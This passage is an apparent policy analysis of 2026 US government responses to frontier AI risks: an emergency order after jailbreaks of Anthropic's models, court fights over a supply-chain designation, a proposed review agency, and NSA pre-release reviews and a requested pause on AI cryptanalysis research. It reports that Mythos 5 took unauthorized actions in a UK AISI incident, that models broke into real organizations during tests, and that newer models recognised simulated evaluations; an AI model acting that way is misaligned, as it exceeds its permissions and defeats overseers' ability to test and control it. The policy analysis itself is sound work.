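Officials had a better argument about the capabilities the safeguards restricted. One told Axios that other models weren't national security threats because they didn't surpass the bar Mythos had set. (Rosen and Covino had written that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 reportedly had similar hacking abilities to Mythos Preview.) If one group could get a little way past Fable 5's safeguards in two days, another might get much further. UK AISI had found universal jailbreaks in every system covered by its 2025 report, and Anthropic expected people to find more.

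That would justify demanding a quick repair, but it's hard to see how the same worry justified an emergency shutdown, since it applied equally on June 9. A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had notified the government of the launch several times and nobody had objected. A source familiar with the government's thinking accused Anthropic of a "lack of seriousness" and said the company could have avoided the order by fixing the problem or pausing access.

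Anthropic's cautious design also made a dispute like this more likely. Its classifiers deliberately block many requests that are probably harmless, to leave a safety margin around the dangerous ones. Someone who gets an answer to a request just inside that margin has bypassed the safeguards without obtaining anything dangerous. People will find more of these minor bypasses when the margin is wider, so a simple count of jailbreaks could make a cautious company's safeguards look weak.

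Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Google have since begun work on a shared scale for judging how serious a jailbreak is. The draft has four criteria: how much capability the jailbreak adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily others could discover it. The result would depend heavily on how officials combined the scores. Suppose a jailbreak scored 0 out of 3 for added capability, and 1, 3 and 3 on the other criteria. Adding the scores gives 7 out of 12, which sounds worrying, while multiplying them gives zero. Multiplying makes more sense here, because a jailbreak does little harm if it only provides something already widely available, even if it is easy to find and use.

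The order didn't fit the risk very well either. An American criminal could have used the bypass as easily as a Russian spy, and Anthropic was already keeping foreign adversaries out, according to Axios. The order cut off allies and foreign-born staff at Anthropic. Once the company shut the models down completely, American defenders who had been using Mythos 5 to find flaws in their own systems lost access too.

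In terms of safety outcomes, the government probably sped up the fix for a minor flaw. It also delayed the public's access to Fable 5 by about 18 days, but some of the people best placed to use that time were without their tool for part of it.

The order also did nothing about loss of control. Officials had focused on which foreigners might misuse Mythos 5, not on what it might do by itself. Less than a month after the controls ended, the model took most of the unauthorized actions in UK AISI's July incident.

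### Retaliation, and two courts that disagree

Some people suspected that the administration was punishing Anthropic. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's senior research official, had publicly called Amodei "a liar" with "a god-complex". Rasser thinks an objective observer could reasonably conclude that personal animosity played a part in the order.

Lin strengthened the suspicion on August 27 by ruling that the government had acted illegally in the earlier dispute. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) calls the government's supporting record "slim". According to Huamani's *Judge* (2026), Lin found that officials had wanted to make a public example of Anthropic for its "arrogance" in criticizing them.

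Her ruling was about the supply-chain designation, though, and in June the government seems at least as likely to have acted out of panic as out of spite. The complaint came from an Anthropic investor, other companies backed it up, and Commerce withdrew the controls in less than three weeks. But because the government never published its evidence, nobody can rule out retaliation, and companies may be slower to believe the next warning even if it is sound.

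The dispute over the designation continued after Lin's ruling because the Pentagon had used two different laws, which Anthropic had to challenge in separate courts. On September 25, the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the designation under the other law. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it from doing national security work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The Pentagon can therefore continue to remove Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it for defense work.

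The government's lawyers had argued before Lin that AI models are "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the Pentagon can't check them as it would check hardware. Many alignment researchers would agree. But every company's models have this problem, so it is a reason to exclude Anthropic only if the Pentagon also has a particular reason to distrust the company. Katsas thought it had one, but Lin found no basis for believing that Anthropic would sabotage its model.

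Both cases continue. Anthropic asked the full Washington appeals court on October 13 to rehear its case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree, because since 2018 it has reversed three major rulings that favored the executive. The California case was also still before an appeals court in October, according to Wilczynski, Farrell and Hefter (2026), in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*.

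### What other developers could learn

The outcome so far is discouraging for companies considering limits on military use. OpenAI signed its own deal with the Pentagon hours after the government punished Anthropic. Anthropic argued in its request for a rehearing that the ruling leaves American companies open to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Employees of OpenAI and Google, however, filed a brief supporting Anthropic. Congress may also step in. *Dispatch from Anthropic v. Department of War Summary Judgment* (2026) reports that the next defense spending bill would stop the government from designating an American company a supply-chain risk for declining contract terms.

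The lesson about reporting flaws is more mixed. A company that has seen a competitor lose its best product within a day of a complaint will probably answer the next complaint faster. It may also become warier of outside researchers or keep quiet about weaknesses its own staff find. One person familiar with the events told Axios that companies "will not screw with the White House", which could mean they will fix problems promptly or avoid drawing attention to them.

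Anthropic responded publicly by promising to tell the government quickly about significant jailbreaks, give it earlier access to models and their safeguards, and assign staff to work with government testers. It also set up a program for researchers to submit jailbreaks of Fable 5. There is no public evidence that any company has started hiding flaws since June, but such evidence would be hard to find.

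Other companies became more cautious about releases, at least for a while. Mayer Brown reported that on June 26 another developer, at the government's request, released new models only to a small group of partners, calling this a "short-term step". Axios reported that OpenAI said the government reviews of its own model were not sustainable.

In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised companies to consider whether they need ways to check users' nationality. Such checks could allow a future order to spare Americans, but officials might then issue these orders more readily because fewer voters would notice.

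### Rasser's review agency

Martijn Rasser, who works on technology policy at the Special Competitive Studies Project, wants Congress to replace this kind of improvisation with an independent agency. He argues that in June the government lacked both a trusted body to evaluate Amazon's claim and a law designed for acting on the findings. Officials need both, because without the law they would still turn to tools like export controls, and without the evaluator they could act on claims that nobody has checked.

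Under Rasser's proposal, the agency would review each frontier model for 30 days before release, with outside evaluators checking the results. If somebody reported an acute threat after release, it would have 72 hours to check the claim and could then impose a temporary order. It would have to explain its decision in writing within 30 days. The burden of proof would rest with the government, courts could review the decision, and an order would lapse if officials missed a deadline. The remedy would depend on what the agency found:

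| Finding | Remedy |
|---|---|
| A narrow jailbreak | A patch and monitoring |
| Moderate help with misuse | Conditions on release, narrower access and more logging |
| A high-risk capability behind safeguards that people can bypass | Temporary restrictions, controlled access and required fixes |
| An acute national security threat | An emergency order, classified review and involvement of other agencies |

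Anthropic would surely have put Amazon's finding in the first row, while officials acted as though it belonged in the last. The table wouldn't have settled that disagreement, but someone other than the company and the White House would have had to choose a row and defend that choice. If the 72 hours had started when Amazon called on Thursday evening, Anthropic would have had an answer by Sunday evening.

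Three days is very short for testing a frontier model. Rasser replies that an emergency review would have to check only one specific claim, using what the agency had already learned before release. He would build the agency around CAISI, which he says has about 30 staff and has received a total of about $30 million since 2024. He cites an estimate that a properly equipped center would need $84 million a year.

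Companies might object that a compulsory 30-day review would slow them down. Rasser answers that most of it would run alongside tests they already do, and that they could plan for a scheduled review but not for a sudden shutdown. He also hopes that foreign customers would trust models that passed, and that allied governments would eventually recognize one another's reviews.

The objection Rasser takes most seriously is capture, where the agency would come to serve the industry it oversees or whichever politicians were in power. Many AI safety researchers already consider CAISI too political, since the commerce secretary can dismiss its director at will. Rasser agrees that CAISI currently has this problem, and sees it as a reason to protect CAISI by law. He also argues that the June order was already a case of capture, because the government acted on one company's private report without independently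 validating it or publishing a record. The agency he proposes would have leaders with fixed, staggered terms, conflict-of-interest rules, several competing outside evaluators and funding from Congress rather than industry fees. It would have to publish unclassified findings, and it would close unless Congress periodically renewed it.

Rasser goes too far in saying that the risk of capture would be "strictly less" than it is now. A well-connected executive can distort one decision by phone, but a captured agency could distort every decision for years, with legal authority. Rasser also wants the agency's reviews to help American companies sell their models abroad. That would give it a reason to pass models, a conflict of interest like the Atomic Energy Commission's. The published findings are probably his best protection against this, because outside experts could notice if the agency was too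 lenient.

The proposal is better than what happened in June and the secretive reviews of unreleased models that the NSA has reportedly carried out since. Its main gap is loss of control, because its remedies mostly deal with misuse after a model's release. Rosen and Covino recommend that CAISI also test models that companies use only internally and examine the risk of losing control of them. An agency with the powers Rasser proposes and this wider role might have asked in June how Mythos 5 behaves when it gets stuck on a hacking task, a month before UK AISI found out by accident.

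## Case two: the NSA's review of unreleased models and the request to pause cryptography research

Since August 2026, the NSA and other agencies have privately examined AI models before release, under a voluntary scheme for companies. This gives the Trump administration a quieter way to influence new models than the export controls it used in June. In early December, Axios reported that the review was stricter than outsiders had realized, and that the administration had also asked AI companies to pause research that could help break encryption. If the report is right, the administration has asked for a pause in one area of research even though it rejects a general pause.

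### What is known about the review

*The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors* (Tucker, 2026) reported on August 7 that many details of the review remained confidential. According to heise online's *Trump grants exclusive access to new AI before anyone else*, the NSA scores new models on its secret benchmark and tells developers the result "as appropriate", which leaves the agency some choice about whom it tells. heise online joked that the government had "voluntold" the developers to take part. The pressure to do so was greater after June, because any developer that turned down the NSA would remember that a letter from the Commerce Department had taken a competitor's best models offline.

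DiMolfetta reported in August that the NSA wanted access to "all" models, but the leaked terms of the scheme cover only closed models with state-of-the-art abilities. The best clue to which companies take part is VandeHei's December report that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told the NSA and CAISI about sensitive results. But a company can do that without submitting every model for a 30-day review, so it is still unclear how many models the NSA examines.

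VandeHei named no models, companies or dates when he wrote that the administration "has rejected or pulled back several" models, and he cited no source, named or anonymous. There may be fewer secret cases than "several" suggests, because the administration had already publicly pulled back Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and another developer limited a release in late June at the government's request. But VandeHei compared the review to "a secret regulatory regime", so he presumably had other cases in mind.

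| Claim | Who stands behind it publicly |
|---|---|
| The NSA wants access to all models | The NSA's deputy director |
| AI companies found weaknesses in encryption now in use | The NSA, British officials, Anthropic and OpenAI |
| The administration rejected or pulled back several models | Axios, with no source named |
| The administration asked companies to pause cryptography research | Axios, with no source named |
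| Officials feared that China could steal the research | Axios, citing unnamed intelligence officials |

The NSA denied on December 8 that it was slowing AI, Barrett reported, but DiMolfetta noted that the denial left open whether the agency had asked for the pause. Axios and the NSA could both be right, because a company can stop looking for ways to break encryption and still train its next model at full speed. VandeHei also attributed the request to "the Trump administration", so it may have come from an office other than the NSA.

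### What the AI companies found

Much of the internet's security relies on calculations that are easy to do and hard to undo. In RSA, one of the oldest methods, a computer multiplies two secret prime numbers and publishes the result. Anyone can use the published number to encrypt a message, but decrypting it requires the primes. If the primes were 53 and 61, the published number would be 3,233, and someone could find the primes by hand. The numbers in use today typically have more than 600 digits. Elliptic-curve methods rely on a different problem, in which a computer starts from a known point on a curve and repeats an operation a secret number of times. An attacker who sees only the final point has to work out that number.

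In a joint statement on December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI said that researchers at each company had independently discovered weaknesses in some of the internet's encryption while testing unreleased models (Anthropic, 2026). The problem lies in the mathematics itself, so the lasting remedy is to switch to a different method. The companies did not say which methods are affected. Matthew Prince, the chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, had received a briefing and hinted at the answer: "Assume anything that uses RSA or Elliptic Curve cryptography." *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) collects his comments and the NSA's announcement.

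In cryptography, a weakness usually means that an attack takes less work than the designers expected, though it may still take far too much to carry out. If they expected an attack to take 2¹²⁸ steps and somebody found one that takes 2¹⁰⁰, a machine doing a billion billion steps a second would still need about 40,000 years. If further research reduced the work to 2⁸⁰ steps, the same machine would need two weeks. These numbers are invented, because the companies have withheld their methods, but they show why a discovery can be harmless today and still alarm a code-breaking agency.

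VandeHei reported that the companies had not cracked encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. In *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, Otto (2026) similarly wrote that officials saw no immediate threat but researchers expected attacks to improve. In *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, Johnson (2026) took the joint statement as a strong sign that encryption would not suddenly collapse.

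The public heard about all this in a confusing order. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026), in *The world is not ending*, traced the events of that week:

- On Monday, November 30, Anthropic said that unreleased models had found a theoretical attack on post-quantum cryptography, the newer methods designed to withstand quantum computers. Independent cryptographers said the attack wasn't practical.
- On Wednesday, the NSA called for a faster move to those same newer methods, citing private disclosures by AI companies. Eight technology companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, supported it.
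- Also on Wednesday, the NSA, CISA and the White House cyber office said there was no "immediate and widespread threat".
- On Saturday, the administration and the two AI companies issued coordinated statements to calm people down. "People don't need to hoard food," an unnamed official said.

Rumors that AI was close to solving P versus NP, a mathematical problem with large implications for encryption, added to the confusion. The joint statement distinguished between the two real discoveries. The weaknesses reported to the government do not affect the post-quantum standards and are unrelated to Anthropic's published attack, which concerns lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions).

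### Why a narrow pause made sense

The companies' own researchers, not government testers, found this hazard. The government then pressed everyone to adopt the remedy and reportedly asked the companies to stop looking for stronger attacks in the meantime.

The NSA understood the threat unusually well because it has broken codes for decades, and its mathematicians can check an attack on paper without guessing what a model intends. VandeHei called it the only federal agency with the skills and staff both to red-team top models and to handle an encryption crisis. Hardly anyone would dispute the claim about encryption, though staff at CAISI and the nuclear weapons laboratories might object to the one about red-teaming.

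The government also had a remedy ready, partly by luck. In 2024, NIST finished its first post-quantum standards, which it developed because large quantum computers would break RSA and elliptic curves. Those standards rest on different mathematics, so they also protect against the weaknesses that the AI companies found. Otto reported that operators of national security systems already faced a January 1 deadline under the NSA's rules for approved algorithms, so the NSA could tell them to hurry. A pause could therefore end once the most important systems had switched. Anthropic and OpenAI moved their own target for switching from several years away to the first half of 2027, but many hospitals and local governments will surely take longer.

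Intelligence officials also wanted to act quickly because they worried that China could steal the companies' research and use it to make progress on cracking encryption, according to VandeHei. He pointed out that the companies secure and police themselves. If researchers stop improving an attack, spies have less to steal. Two days after VandeHei's report appeared, the NSA was describing its work with AI companies to counter foreign spying, DiMolfetta reported.

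The request was also easy to grant, which probably mattered as much as anything else. AI companies don't make money by breaking encryption, so pausing that work costs them little revenue and doesn't delay their next product.

A pause does less for information that spies already have. In the announcement that Tsai quoted, the NSA said adversaries were collecting encrypted information now to decrypt it later. Suppose a clinic sends a medical record today that must stay private for ten years, and an attack becomes practical in three. The record will be exposed for the last seven years, or for six and a half if a pause delays the attack by six months. Switching to the new methods next month would protect everything the clinic sends from then on, but nothing that spies have already recorded.

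The joint statement cites Shafi Goldwasser, a leading cryptographer, for the main objection to a pause, which is that slowing legitimate research won't prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries. The discoveries came from tests of general-purpose models, not special code-breaking machines, so any developer whose models become good enough at mathematics might repeat them. If Chinese models are four to nine months behind American ones, as most of the estimates suggest, a pause may gain defenders months rather than years. The extra time would be nearly useless unless they spent it switching to new encryption.

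A broad pause could also do harm. People trust an encryption method because many experts have tried to break it and failed. If the companies had stopped testing post-quantum methods too, the world would have been rushing to adopt methods that the companies were no longer testing with the strongest AI models. Anthropic published its attack on lattice methods at the end of November, so the request either didn't cover that work or didn't keep Anthropic from publishing it. Otto concluded that organizations should be able to replace any encryption method quickly and should not rely on only one.

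### Whether the companies complied

VandeHei wrote that it is unclear whether all the companies paused. The joint statement doesn't mention a request. Anthropic and OpenAI defended their testing by arguing that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act, and they seemed to cite Goldwasser to disagree politely with someone. Google, the third company in VandeHei's account, did not join the statement.

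The two companies did describe measures close to a partial pause. They restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their most capable models and withheld their methods. They also said they were strengthening safeguards to keep their models, including those used only internally, from helping to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. If a company's own researchers can't use its best model for such work, the research will slow down even without a formal pause. But the companies can make exceptions for their own staff, and nobody outside the companies has said how they would check.

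### Whether officials would do the same for loss of control

In the summer of 2026, while the companies were privately discussing encryption with the administration, their models were breaking into real organizations during tests. The administration reportedly responded to the encryption findings by asking for a pause in cryptography research. Nobody has reported a similar request after the break-ins. OpenAI paused its training on its own initiative, and Treasury Secretary Bessent later said that executives who feared losing control of their models should slow down. The comparison is rough, and officials may have done more in secret, but in public they have treated weak encryption as a problem for the government and left the companies to deal with misbehaving models.

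The reasons for acting on encryption mostly don't apply to loss of control. Evidence that a model is escaping control usually takes the form of odd behavior in a long transcript, which reasonable people can interpret differently. Even Anthropic changed its interpretation of its own incidents. No safer type of model is ready to replace the current ones, so officials couldn't easily say when a pause should end. Fear of China would probably count against a pause, because holding back a whole model, unlike holding back an attack on encryption, gives up part of the American lead. The companies would also lose far more money.

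Researchers could narrow this difference with tests that others can repeat. NSA staff could run a simulation like the one Anthropic built after its incidents and count how often a model took a harmful action, without having to settle why. If a developer agreed to hold back a model until the rate fell below a set level, the pause would have a defined end. The test would work only if the model couldn't recognize the simulation, and Anthropic's newer models did.

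The encryption case also suggests that private disclosure can matter more than the formal review. The companies made these discoveries during their own testing and consulted the government without waiting for a 30-day preview just before launch. A developer that saw signs of losing control of a model during training could use the same channel. But the NSA would have to want that information, and it has a much more obvious interest in an agent that attacks networks than in one that deceives its developer.

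### Clayton's task force

Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence and chair of the Super Intelligence Force, publicly represented the government that week. VandeHei thinks the NSA's hidden role in AI safety almost certainly influenced Trump's choice of Clayton to lead the task force in October, because Clayton oversees the intelligence agencies, including the NSA. Clayton was new to intelligence work. His Senate confirmation hearing was on July 15, less than three months before Trump gave him the task force.

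The force coordinates the federal effort on AI and reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Trump said it would consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organizations, operators of critical infrastructure and AI companies. Its members include Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) also lists Vice President JD Vance and Bessent as members.

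The force has no known legal powers of its own, but several of its members do. The Federal Trade Commission can sue companies that deceive consumers, the Treasury can impose sanctions, and the Pentagon can exclude suppliers, as it did with Anthropic. A chairman who brings these officials together can put a lot of pressure on a company without a new law. The government can also use these powers to punish a company that has only annoyed it.

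In his statement about encryption, Clayton said it was critical that the companies act responsibly, "as they committed in the historic White House Accord", Caputo and colleagues reported. The companies had signed that accord on September 29. It is voluntary and provides for independent audits and protections against unintended access to systems, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). A voluntary promise can still have legal consequences. If a company publicly promised an audit and never had one, Ferguson's commission could in principle accuse it of deceiving its customers.

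Trump's announcement put keeping America in the lead first and protecting Americans' interests second. Clayton also mentioned both leadership and safety. The same combination caused trouble for the Atomic Energy Commission, which had to both encourage an industry and regulate it. In the encryption case the two goals were mostly compatible, since secure encryption is good for American business and for everyone else. They would conflict if the safest choice were to hold back the best American model for six months.

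### Candor without an outside check

Confidentiality probably made the companies more willing to talk. Anthropic told the administration about some of its most sensitive research while fighting the Pentagon in court. Michael, who had publicly called Anthropic's chief executive a liar, later joined the task force. Anthropic might have said less if it had expected its report to become public. Early publication could also have shown foreign agencies where to look. Even the vague warnings in December disrupted markets. Caputo and colleagues reported that Bitcoin and other cryptocurrencies plunged while shares in cybersecurity companies soared.

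But secrecy can also delay the remedy. VandeHei wrote that the matter had been developing in private since the summer, and the NSA issued its warning on December 2. The companies are withholding exactly when they made the discoveries, so outsiders can't tell whether officials used those months to prepare good guidance or just waited. If the companies first reported the weaknesses in August, for example, a bank that would have started switching immediately lost about four months.

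The NSA's two missions also give it a conflict of interest, because a weakness that few others know about could help it read foreign communications. A pause would keep that weakness useful for longer against governments that were slow to change their encryption. There is no evidence that the NSA had this in mind, and it behaved much better than it did with EternalBlue, warning the public within months rather than years, and sooner than even the companies had expected. It may have learned from that case, or realized that a secret known to at least three companies wouldn't last.

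Sharing a secret with the government doesn't guarantee its safety either. In November, Nextgov ran the headline "CIA, ODNI unclassified intelligence system hacked". ODNI is Clayton's office. Officials would presumably keep details of an attack on encryption in a classified system, but every additional copy gives spies another target.

The encryption warning had some outside support. British officials confirmed the undisclosed discovery and agreed that it posed no immediate threat, and Prince vouched for its importance after his briefing. The reported rejections of AI models have no such support. A company that disagreed with the NSA would find it hard to complain in public, and a competitor could benefit from a rejection without anyone noticing. If the NSA approved a dangerous model, the public might never learn of the mistake.

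VandeHei called the handling of the encryption findings "smart, proactive thinking". That is a fair judgment of the public warning, but nobody can yet say the same about the secret rejections. The NSA could make those rejections easier to judge, without revealing its benchmark, by publishing twice a year how many models it had examined, how many it had delayed and for how long, and whether each delay was because of hacking, weapons, theft or the model's own behavior. The reasons would also show whether the review had ever held back a model because of loss of control.
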